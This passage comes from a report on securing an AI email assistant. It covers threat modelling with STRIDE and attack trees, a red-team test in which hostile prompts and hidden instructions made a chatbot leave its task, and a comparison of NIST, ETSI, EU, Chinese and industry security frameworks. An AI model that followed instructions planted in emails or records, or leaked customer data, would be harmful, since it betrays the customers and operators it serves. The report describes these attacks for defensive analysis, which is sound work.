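| Tampering | Integrity | Poisoning of data or the model | Someone plants instructions in a customer record |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can deny what they did) | Nobody can trace an output to its source | No log shows which email caused a message |
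| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Queries recover training data | The assistant sends a record to the wrong person |
| Denial of service | Availability | Inputs exhaust computing resources | Very long emails hold up the queue |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Bypassing the model's safety training | A stranger's email uses the assistant's right to search records |

The types overlap, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* concedes. This does little harm, since listing a threat twice is better than missing it.

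A more serious drawback is that the AI version narrows some of the original types. Under information disclosure, it directs the analyst to the model's training data, but the mail assistant's most valuable data is in a customer database. A team that used only the new column could miss the worst leak, so it should add the column to the original list rather than replace it. The name is also ambiguous. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) had already used it for a different method, which starts from the ways each asset in a machine learning project can fail.

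Like testing, STRIDE can miss attacks that span several parts of a system if the team examines each part only on its own, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* acknowledges. An attack tree helps by putting the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it underneath. For an email that steals customer records, one branch has four conditions: the text must reach the model, the model must follow it, the search must return other people's records, and the sending tool must accept the attacker's address. Blocking any of these stops that route.

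### The STRIDE-AI chatbot test

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on a chatbot similar to the mail assistant. It answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails, and it ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The researchers put together 50 hostile prompts in five groups of ten, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in retrieved documents, and ran each prompt three times. Two reviewers judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content.

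At first 80% of the attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 15% after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and wrapped the emails in tags marking them as data.

This is weak evidence for the method, because the drop measures the effect of two fixes that a team could have picked from any guide to prompt injection. It is also weak evidence for the fixes, because the paper reports no attacks rewritten to get around the tags, which a real attacker would try next, and the test covered one small model in one sandbox. The percentages can't all be exact, as 15% of 150 runs is 22.5 successes. In the most alarming reply, the chatbot said it had made an angry customer an administrator, then printed a list of passwords. The model may have made this up, since the paper describes no tool or user database that would have let it do either.

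### Ranking the threats and deciding what to accept

STRIDE-AI scores a threat by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and below 6 low. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz scored injection in their chatbot as critical (4 × 5 = 20) before the fixes and medium (2 × 5 = 10) afterwards.

If the mail assistant had the same 15% success rate, the 20 attacks it faces each day would cause three leaks of customer records. Few owners would call that a medium risk. The formula also gives a catastrophic but unlikely attack a score of 1 × 5, which counts as low.

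Microsoft argues against multiplying impact by likelihood for systems that operate at very large scale. It proposes using impact to set priority and likelihood to choose the type of response, because staff can deal with rare, severe failures but frequent ones need automatic controls. The mail assistant is big enough for this argument to apply. A fault that affects one message in a million would occur about every five days, and so would a successful attack if only 1% of the 20 daily attempts worked. But impact alone can't rank several severe threats. For attackers up to OC3, the tier it plans for, the company behind the assistant ranks threats by impact first and then by how often it expects each attack to succeed. Threats that only a stronger attacker could carry out go at the end of the list, whatever their impact.

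The company must then decide what to do about each threat. It can add a control, remove the feature, ask the supplier for evidence or accept the risk. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg told product teams to identify the threats they left unaddressed and justify leaving them. Microsoft says a team should rethink any feature it cannot defend without unacceptable harm. For each risk it accepts, the mail company records a reason, a review date and the name of the person who accepted it.

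| Rank | Threat | Lowest tier able to try it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email makes the assistant send customer records outside the company | OC1 | Treat before release |
| 2 | An email makes the assistant send customers false bank details in the company's name | OC1 | Treat before release |
| 3 | Someone plants instructions in a customer record, and the assistant follows them whenever it retrieves that record | OC2, or an insider | Treat before release |
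| 4 | A thief uses the company's key to the hosted model | OC1 if the key is exposed, otherwise OC3 | Treat, and ask the supplier what a stolen key would reveal |
| 5 | A flood of long emails delays replies and raises the bill | OC1 | Set a quota and accept some delay |
| 6 | A state agency breaks into the supplier and reads the prompts | OC4 | Accept, with a director's signature |

The ranking depends on the tier of attacker the company assumes. The sixth threat could do as much damage as the first, but it comes last only because it takes an OC4 attacker, and the company does not expect a state agency to want its customers' details. If the company handled mail for a defence ministry, the sixth threat would move to or near the top, and the company might have to give up the hosted model. If the company planned only for amateurs, the third threat would also move to the end of the list, and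 a test with copied attack texts might be enough for the first.

### How threat models go wrong

Some threat models cover only the model, with long sections on jailbreaks and training data, and leave out which tools the system can call and whom it can write to. Published methods can encourage this. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three on the email-reading system and compared the results with OWASP's list for LLM applications. The one that followed STRIDE most closely missed prompt injection. None of the three found any threat under excessive agency, improper output handling or the supply chain. The researchers examined only the processes that used a model and the flows in and out of them, which may explain some of the gaps, and they tested only one system. Still, a team that relied on any of these methods alone would have had a poor list of threats.

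Other threat models omit the supplier's part. They usually show a single box labelled "LLM", with nothing about who runs it. Mauri and Damiani warn that much of the attack surface may be outside the control of the organisation using the system. The mail company can't inspect the supplier's servers, but it can ask who can read its prompts, how long the supplier keeps them and when the model will change. If the supplier doesn't answer, the team should record its assumptions. Automation is unlikely to fill this gap. *ASTRIDE* (2025), for example, uses AI models to generate a list of threats from an architecture diagram, so the list depends on what the diagram includes.

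A copied threat list is easy to spot because it would apply equally well to another product. It may include poisoned training data even though the company doesn't train models. An entry such as "Prompt injection: high" could appear in any threat model. The first row of the table above is more useful because it gives the attack route, the permission and the loss, and a tester can try the attack.

Risk scores can also hide guesses, especially when they are given without a source or reason. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz admit that their scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement. Huang and colleagues try to reduce this dependence by scoring controls from 0 to 3 on evidence that others can inspect, such as configuration files and scan reports. They then use fixed rules to turn those scores into a feasibility level for each attack, which they say is not a probability. The same scores always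 give the same result, which helps an auditor, but people chose the rules, so the results can be consistent and still wrong.

A simpler remedy is to write down where each number came from. The mail company has no data to support its assumption of 20 attacks a day, and an attacker who finds an email that works could send a thousand copies the next morning. The threat model should state both facts next to the figure, and the team should replace the figure once it has a few months of logs.

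## What governments and standards bodies require

A threat model shows a company which attacks matter to it. Customers, auditors and regulators will also ask how its work compares with published requirements. Governments and standards bodies have written many of these for AI, but few bind an ordinary private company. The US documents are mostly voluntary, and the most specific ones are unfinished. Europe has a finished voluntary standard and a binding law whose main security article covers only certain uses of AI.

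### The US AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 for any organisation that develops, deploys or uses AI. The framework is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's context and risks, "measure" covers testing and analysis, and "manage" covers the decisions that follow. The framework lists security as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Under "measure", NIST asks the organisation to evaluate the system's security and resilience and document the result, but does not prescribe a test or a pass mark.

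*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI RMF refers to older NIST documents for security. One is the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a list of security outcomes that any organisation might aim for. Another is the Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the AI RMF and describes a process for managing the security of any information system. NIST says organisations can use its frameworks together, because an AI system's security depends heavily on the computers and networks it runs on.

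In July 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the AI RMF to 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of these risks, information security, covers both attackers' use of AI and attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection and data poisoning. The profile suggests more than 200 actions across the 12 risks, including red teaming to test how well a system resists prompt injection.

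The evidence that an organisation follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is its own documentation. A customer whose supplier claims to follow the framework should therefore ask for the security evaluation that the "measure" function calls for, since a supplier that has followed the framework will have one.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

IR 8596, by Megas and colleagues, is a draft of more specific guidance. It is a "community profile" of the CSF, meaning that it prioritizes the CSF's existing outcomes for one setting. The CSF groups its outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft goes through them and proposes priorities and AI-specific considerations in three focus areas, Secure, Defend and Thwart.

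Secure is the only focus area about protecting AI systems. Defend covers using AI in a company's own defences, such as sorting through security alerts, and Thwart covers attackers who use AI. The owner of the mail assistant would use Secure for the assistant, its data and its supply chain, and Thwart for the well-written phishing emails that its staff now receive. A company could truthfully say that it uses the profile after working through only Defend, so a buyer needs to ask which focus area the claim covers.

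Megas and colleagues assume that readers already have a cybersecurity programme. They leave "AI" undefined so that their profile applies as broadly as possible. They intend the profile's outcomes to be useful in security assessments, but each outcome describes a state to reach, and an organisation has to find its own evidence that it has reached that state.

The profile is voluntary and still at an early stage. Megas and colleagues published it on 16 December 2025 as an "initial preliminary draft", the stage before the initial public draft, and comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST's project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, lists three further working sessions in April and May 2026. In mid-November, the status on the page was still "Reviewing Comments". A contract that requires compliance with the profile would refer to a text that NIST may still change substantially.

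### How an overlay adapts a control

SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue, contains over a thousand controls and control enhancements (extensions to a basic control). US federal agencies must choose controls from it for their own systems and usually start from a baseline, a ready-made set for systems of low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular technology or situation. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists the ways to do this: selecting controls from the catalogue, modifying them, adding guidance, and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST does not require anyone to use the AI overlays.

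The fullest example so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued in January for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. NIST matched the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy to controls, identified which controls an organisation should already have from the moderate baseline, and tailored the controls to two uses of predictive AI.

| Control | Already in the moderate baseline? | What the overlay adds |
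|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Applies the control to services and AI agents as well as people, and suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline and model service |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Fills in how often to scan: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
| SA-11(02), threat modelling by developers | No | Has developers track weaknesses in the model, the datasets and the tools up to deployment |
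| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | No | Calls for tests of whether an attacker can extract training data or details of the model |

The outline covers 11 controls in this way. For each, NIST adds to the "discussion", the explanatory text that accompanies a control. It fills in a value only for RA-05 and does not change the wording of any requirement. An assessor checking least privilege would therefore apply the same requirement as before, with better guidance on how to interpret it. The substantive additions are the six controls that are not in the moderate baseline.

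One entry, SI-03(08) on detecting unauthorised commands, would transfer badly to generative AI. NIST suggests that software check incoming data for system commands, much as it would for SQL injection. That is reasonable for a program that forecasts machine failures from sensor readings, but in a language model any sentence can act as a command. For this reason, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against the comparison with SQL injection.

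NIST plans five documents in the series:

- IR 8605: overview and method
- IR 8605A: using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- IR 8605B: adapting and using generative AI
- IR 8605C: controls for AI developers
- IR 8605D: using AI agents, singly or in groups

In January, NIST expected to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the end of June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027. It missed the June date. At the start of December 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. NIST has not published a full public draft of any overlay, and it has only briefly described those for generative AI and agents, the two that the mail company needs. The attack numbers may change, since NIST is taking comments on a new edition of the taxonomy.

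In the meantime, a company can use the method itself. For the mail assistant, it might keep the wording of RA-05 and fill in the frequency as "before release, whenever the supplier changes the model, and every month". Under AC-06, it could add that the assistant has its own account and may read only the record of the customer it is answering. Both entries would give an assessor something definite to check, unlike a general statement that the company follows SP 800-53.

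### The US bank examiners' framework

Industry regulators have begun to write their own guidance. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. Its 16 components range from permitted use to internal audit and fall into six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC aims it mainly at generative AI and agents, because separate guidance already covers other models.

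The OCC ties the strength of a bank's controls to what could go wrong and puts little weight on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By that reasoning, the mail assistant's ability to send messages without approval matters more than which model it uses. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that banks may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface.

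Under "assurance", the OCC looks for evidence from testing, documentation, supplier checks and internal audit that controls "continue to operate effectively". Before deployment, a bank might record what an agent is for, who may call on it, which data it can reach, what it may do, and when a person must review or stop it. These records resemble the threat model for the mail assistant, so a company with a good threat model would already have much of the material.

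Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks. The wording fits this reading, since the OCC mostly writes that a bank "may" or "could" do something. Examiners will still use the document, and a bank that cannot answer questions based on it will probably have a difficult examination. Suppliers to banks can expect some of the same questions.

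### ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code

The most complete set of AI security requirements now in force as a standard is Europe's EN 304 223, which began as British policy. In January 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, with 13 principles, and intended it as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April and adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. The definition of end-users still mentions the British code, where the group is said to exist because "the voluntary Code has placed expectations on Developers" and others to protect them.

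National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Adoption gives the text the standing of a national standard, but companies have to follow it only if a contract or regulator requires it. It covers AI models and systems that organisations deploy, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research.

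| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threat evaluation and risk management; 4. Human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Protection of assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation of data, models and prompts; 9. Testing and evaluation |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with end-users and affected entities |
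| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates and patches; 12. Monitoring |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models |

Each principle contains numbered provisions. In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an organisation can claim to conform without following any "should" provision. The difference matters a good deal in the four areas below.

| Subject | Requirement | Recommendation |
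|---|---|---|
| Threat management | Developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks" | They "should" review the threat model regularly and make it cover attacks specific to AI |
| Supply chain | Developers and operators "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using" | Organisations that use an outside provider "should ensure that the provider is adhering" to the standard |
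| Testing | Operators "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed" | Developers and operators "should use independent security testers" with relevant skills |
| Monitoring | Operators "shall log system and user actions" | Operators "should analyse their logs" for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour |

A company can meet ETSI's monitoring requirement by keeping logs, even if no one reads them. It can meet the testing requirement by having its own staff test the product, and ETSI sets no minimum number of attacks and no limit on how many may succeed. ETSI recommends that developers retest after a major update but does not require it. Buyers who rely on the standard would benefit from asking which recommendations the seller follows.

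ETSI's examples of AI-specific attacks are also a poor guide for many users. The threat-modelling provision names data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, which all involve a model's training data. Prompt injection appears in the introduction but in none of the provisions. The mail company doesn't train a model, so it would miss the top threats on its own list if it worked only from these three examples.

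A broader provision does cover prompt injection. It requires developers and operators to build AI systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and ETSI defines such attacks widely enough to include any crafted input that leads to an unintended outcome. No system built on a current language model could meet a strict reading of this requirement. ETSI seems to recognise this, since it warns elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their owners apply. It is more sensible to read the provision as applying to the system as a whole, which can withstand an attack even when the model follows instructions in a hostile email, as long as the surrounding software stops the records from leaking.

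Much of the evidence the standard calls for consists of documents and records: an inventory of assets, an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, risk assessments, test results, logs, and plans for incidents and recovery. A companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess an organisation against the standard's provisions.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds companies that place AI systems on the EU market or use them there. Its main security rule, Article 15, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. These systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model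 err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The provider describes its security measures in the system's technical documentation and puts the system through a conformity assessment.

The recruiter's CV software from the first section would probably count as high-risk, but a mail assistant that answers customers' questions probably would not. If the mail company handles the personal data of people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation still requires it to have security appropriate to the risk and to test its security measures regularly, whether or not the software uses AI.

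As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists as high-risk. The current consolidated text of the Act is the reliable source for deadlines, since older guides give the 2026 date.

Article 15 is too general to test against, so the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for more detailed standards. The draft on cybersecurity is prEN 18282. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a separate document that lists the AI Act only as background reading, so a company cannot use conformity with it to prove compliance with Article 15.

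Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind the mail assistant, have had their own duties since 2 August 2025. Those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance. Signatories commit to stating which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and criminal groups. They also commit to protecting the weights, hardening access to them and checking that the protection works.

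The security commitments in the code mainly concern theft of the model, so the mail company can learn little from them, or from RAND's security levels, about how the model handles a hostile email.

### China and Singapore

China's standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, published basic security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024. A national standard based on them, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but providers can hardly ignore the requirements in practice, because the authorities use them in the security assessment that providers must pass before launching a service to the public in China.

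The 2024 text is unusual in setting pass marks. A provider must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. It must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 from it must be acceptable. The provider must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

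These figures make the requirements easy to check, but they measure little of what this report means by security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the 31 risks in the text mostly concern content, such as politically forbidden material, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A fixed bank of questions also tests only ordinary wording, so a 95% refusal rate would offer little protection against an attacker who can keep rephrasing.

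Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary Guidelines on Securing AI Systems in October 2024 for organisations that adopt AI, with a companion guide of practical measures. The guidelines start with a risk assessment and cover the system from planning to end of life, much as ETSI's five phases do. Each organisation decides which measures its risks justify, and the guidelines set no pass-or-fail criteria. A year later the agency opened a consultation on an addendum about AI agents.

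### Applying EN 304 223 to the mail assistant

ETSI assigns duties by role, so the mail company must first work out which roles it has. It is a System Operator because it deploys the model in its own business. It is also a Developer, since that role includes anyone who creates or adapts an AI system, and the company wrote the software that assembles the prompts and calls the tools. It is a Data Custodian because it controls the customer records. The supplier is a Developer of the model, but the company still has the duties of all three of its own roles.

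| Subject | The mail company | The model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Shall model threats to the whole assistant and tell end-users about those that remain | Shall tell the company about threats it cannot resolve, such as prompt injection |
| Permissions | Shall give the assistant only the access it needs, and assess the risk of that access | Has no say over the company's mail server and database |
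| Supply chain | Shall carry out due diligence on the supplier and re-run evaluations of the model | Shall document where its public training data came from; should share its system documentation |
| Testing | Shall test the assistant before deployment | Shall test the model before release and support the company's tests; should share its findings |
| Data in prompts | Shall tell end-users how and where it uses and stores their data | Shall give the company the information it needs to do so |
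| Changes to the model | Shall tell end-users before it updates the model | Shall give notice of security updates; should offer preview access and versioned interfaces |
| Monitoring and misuse | Shall log what the system and its users do; should analyse the logs | Shall limit attacks through its interface, for example by capping the rate of requests |
| Incidents | Shall have and test an incident plan and a recovery plan | Shall do the same |

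The provision on permissions has the most immediate effect because it addresses the company's top threat, an email that makes the assistant send customer records to a stranger. The company would struggle to justify giving the assistant access to every record and permission to email any address just to answer one customer's question. Ordinary code could restrict each search to that customer's records and send replies only to the address on file. An attacker who forged the customer's name would then, at worst, cause the real customer to receive an unwanted email.

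Narrower permissions do not help with the second threat, in which an email makes the assistant send customers false bank details, because the assistant is allowed to write to those customers. The company might hold any message containing an account number until an employee approves it. Where a company relies on human oversight as a control, ETSI requires it to design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. With 200,000 messages a day, this means the filter that selects messages for review needs testing as carefully as the assistant does.

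The threat model left open who can read the company's prompts and how long the supplier keeps them. The standard requires an outside developer like the supplier to provide this kind of information about end-users' data. The customers who write in should probably count as end-users, since they are consumers who interact with the assistant, if only by email. If the company treated them only as "affected entities", it would owe them very little, because the only provision that mentions this group is a recommendation to support them during and after an incident.

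All of this depends on the supplier having agreed to follow EN 304 223. The standard gives the mail company no power over a supplier that hasn't agreed, and it only recommends choosing a compliant one, since that provision uses "should". The company therefore needs to write the supplier's duties into the contract, along with the recommendations it cares about most: sharing test findings, early access to new versions of the model, and the option of staying on an old version while the company tests the new one.

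A small customer may not be able to get these terms from a large model developer. It may still use a poorly documented or poorly secured model, but it has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls to reduce it, and share the documentation with its end-users.

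## Industry frameworks and how all the frameworks compare

Government documents leave engineers with many decisions to make. For example, ETSI requires a test before deployment but does not specify which attacks to try. Technology companies and non-profit groups have published more detailed technical frameworks. These are all voluntary, and the publishers usually benefit when other organisations adopt them.

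The main industry frameworks suit different jobs. A team can use Google's Secure AI Framework as a first checklist, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix to divide the work and question suppliers. It can use OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard to check a system, and Cisco's framework to plan which attacks to test.

### Google's Secure AI Framework and its successor

Google introduced the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 as six general principles, and later added a map of risks and a list of controls. The list, *Controls*, has 24 entries in six groups: data, infrastructure, model, application, assurance and governance. Each entry briefly describes the control and states which risks it addresses and who can implement it. Google recognises only two parties, "model creators" and "model consumers". The mail company is a model consumer, so it can skip the controls on training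 data and read the rest in well under an hour.

Google's list maps prompt injection to input validation, output validation, and adversarial training and testing, along with the general assurance and governance controls that apply to every risk. It places "agent permissions", which limits an agent's tools and actions, under other risks such as "rogue actions", so someone who looks up only prompt injection could miss the most useful control. For the mail assistant, narrower permissions would do more against the top threat than a filter would. Google's *Focus on Agents* connects the two risks by naming indirect prompt injection as a cause of rogue actions. It also treats the display of an agent's answer as a security boundary, because an agent can leak data through an image URL, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

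None of the 24 controls calls for a Google product, but Google has a commercial interest in SAIF. Google Cloud's (2025) guide to the framework ends with a section on securing AI "with SAIF and Google Cloud".

In September 2025 Google donated SAIF data, including the risk map, to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). CoSAI is a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, and its founding members include Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Cisco. CoSAI publishes the map as data files that software can read, and replaces Google's two parties with seven to separate the company that trains a model from the one that builds an application on it. It deliberately leaves out scores and maturity grades.

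That seems wise, given how little a self-assessment can show. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks whether the team has tested how its agent handles prompt injection. A team could answer yes whether it had pasted in three attacks from a website or paid professionals to attack the agent for a month.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix, released in June 2026, contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains. The matrix includes everything in CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so many of its controls cover ordinary matters such as encryption, data centres and staff. A domain on model security adds 13 controls on subjects such as protecting the model's weights.

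CSA assigns the controls to five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. A company lists its AI systems, selects the controls for its role, implements them using CSA's guidelines, and checks the result with a questionnaire of 320 questions. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), this supporting material is as important as the controls. The questionnaire is probably the most useful part for the mail company, which cannot inspect its model supplier's servers but can send the supplier the questions.

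CSA also runs a public registry of self-assessments and a certification programme based on the matrix, so it benefits when companies adopt it.

### The AI Security Verification Standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists requirements for checking an AI system. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which range from training data to monitoring. One chapter covers agents and another covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. OWASP excludes anything that an assessor cannot objectively check by testing, inspection or audit, and leaves governance and risk assessment to other documents.

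Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, particularly those that deal with customers or personal data, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most of them. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, high-value targets and other systems that need to resist sophisticated attacks.

Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can easily check this by comparing the schedule with the records, but the requirement isn't strict, because the company defines its own schedule. A company that changed its agent's credentials every five years would pass.

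*OWASP AISVS 1.0* (Beard) covers agents in more detail than the other industry frameworks do. It mentions limits on how long an agent may run, human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of tools and a way to shut the agent down. For each requirement, a companion wiki describes the attacks countered, the steps an auditor can take and the problems that remain.

OWASP describes AISVS as vendor-neutral, but companies that sell AI security products sponsor a related OWASP project, which publishes the Top 10 lists. F5 and WitnessAI became sponsors in September 2026. Assessors also have an interest in companies adopting AISVS. Beard, who urges companies to adopt it early, works for LRQA, which sells assurance services.

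### Cisco's framework

Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, published in December 2025, is a threat catalogue with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. The objective "goal hijacking", for example, includes "direct prompt injection" and three other techniques. The framework also lists 25 categories of harmful content, which a team concerned only with security may not need.

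A team picks the objectives that would hurt its business most and builds tests from the techniques listed under them. The team will need another document for defences, since Chang and colleagues mostly describe attacks and promise to publish mitigations later. Cisco sells AI security products, and the paper sometimes calls its readers "customers".

### The frameworks side by side

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes by which an organisation handles AI. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls in the standard, grouped under nine objectives. Accredited bodies certify organisations against it, typically for three years with annual audits.

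The table leaves out NIST's Cyber AI Profile and control overlays, because both are unfinished.

| Document | Kind | Written for | Life cycle | Agents | Detail of controls | Testing | Pass mark | Certification | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Risk-management process | Anyone who builds or uses AI | All | Little | Low | Evaluation, method open | None | No | None by itself |
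| ETSI EN 304 223 | Standard | Developers, operators, data custodians | All | Through limits on permissions | Medium | Required before deployment | None | Assessment method exists | None by itself |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law | Mainly providers and deployers | All | Not separately | Low | Required | Provider sets it | Conformity assessment | Binding |
| China's requirements for generative AI services | Standard | Providers of public services | Training and operation | Not a focus | Medium | Required | Yes, mostly for content | Official assessment before launch | Used in a compulsory assessment |
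| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | All | Little | Low | Audits of the organisation | None | Yes | None by itself |
| MITRE ATLAS | Threat catalogue | Testers and defenders | All | Yes | Low | No | None | No | None |
| OWASP Top 10 lists | Threat catalogue | Developers | Mostly the application | Yes, in a separate list | Medium | Advised | None | No | None |
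| Cisco's framework | Threat catalogue | Security teams | All | Yes | Low | No | None | No | None |
| SAIF and the CoSAI Risk Map | Control catalogue | Two parties in SAIF, seven in CoSAI | All | Yes | Low | Red teaming | None | No | None |
| AI Controls Matrix | Control catalogue | Five roles | All | Partly | Medium | Mostly questionnaire and audit | None | Yes, through CSA | None |
| AISVS | Control catalogue written as checks | Developers, testers, auditors | All | Yes, in detail | High | Testing, inspection or audit | Each requirement met or not | Open to outside assessors | None |

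Nearly all the documents cover the whole life cycle, so technical detail and legal force are better grounds for choosing between them. The EU AI Act is the only binding law in the table, but its security article has too little detail for an engineer to rely on alone. The most technically detailed document is AISVS, which is voluntary. A company that wants to meet its legal duties and resist attack will therefore need more than one document.

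The pass-mark column is the most disappointing because China's figures mostly concern content and none of the documents sets a maximum attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed). The omission is understandable, since a rate that is tolerable for a shop's chatbot would be disastrous for an agent that makes payments. But a company can satisfy any of these documents and still know very little about how often an attack on its system would work.

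Voluntary documents sometimes gain legal weight. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, though the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026.

### Studies of overlap and gaps

Several authors have tried to measure how much the frameworks overlap. Some of them own one of the frameworks they compare, which makes their results hard to trust.

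In Cisco's comparison, Chang and colleagues rated MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and "industry" frameworks "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven dimensions. They gave their own framework a "yes" on all seven, and the other four columns a total of 3 out of a possible 28. Several of the dimensions, including multiple agents, multiple types of media and "unified integration", repeat the principles Cisco used to design its framework. None covers whether a document contains controls that an assessor can check, and Cisco's framework would have done badly on that. The table is useful for finding out what Cisco's catalogue adds, but it has little value as a ranking.

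CSA judged how fully other frameworks cover each of its 247 control objectives, and *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports the figures. AIC4 is a catalogue from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, and AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents.

| Framework | Covers fully | Covers partly | Does not cover | CSA's rating of the alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 85% | 14% | 1% | Highest |
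| ISO/IEC 42001 | 59% | 39% | 2% | High |
| AIUC-1 | 28% | 30% | 42% | High |
| EU AI Act | 20% | 45% | 34% | Moderate |
| NIST AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | 7% | 48% | 45% | Lower |

The percentages show only what CSA's matrix contains that the other documents lack, so a duty in the EU AI Act that CSA overlooked would not affect them. A company therefore cannot conclude from the table that implementing the matrix will make it compliant with the Act.

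The ratings in the last column also depend heavily on judgement. AIUC-1 leaves out a larger share of CSA's controls than the EU AI Act does, but gets a higher rating. Bregkou explains that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 gaps concern matters such as physical security, which it deliberately leaves to other standards. That is a fair point, but NIST's frameworks get the lowest rating even though Bregkou describes their gaps as intentional too.

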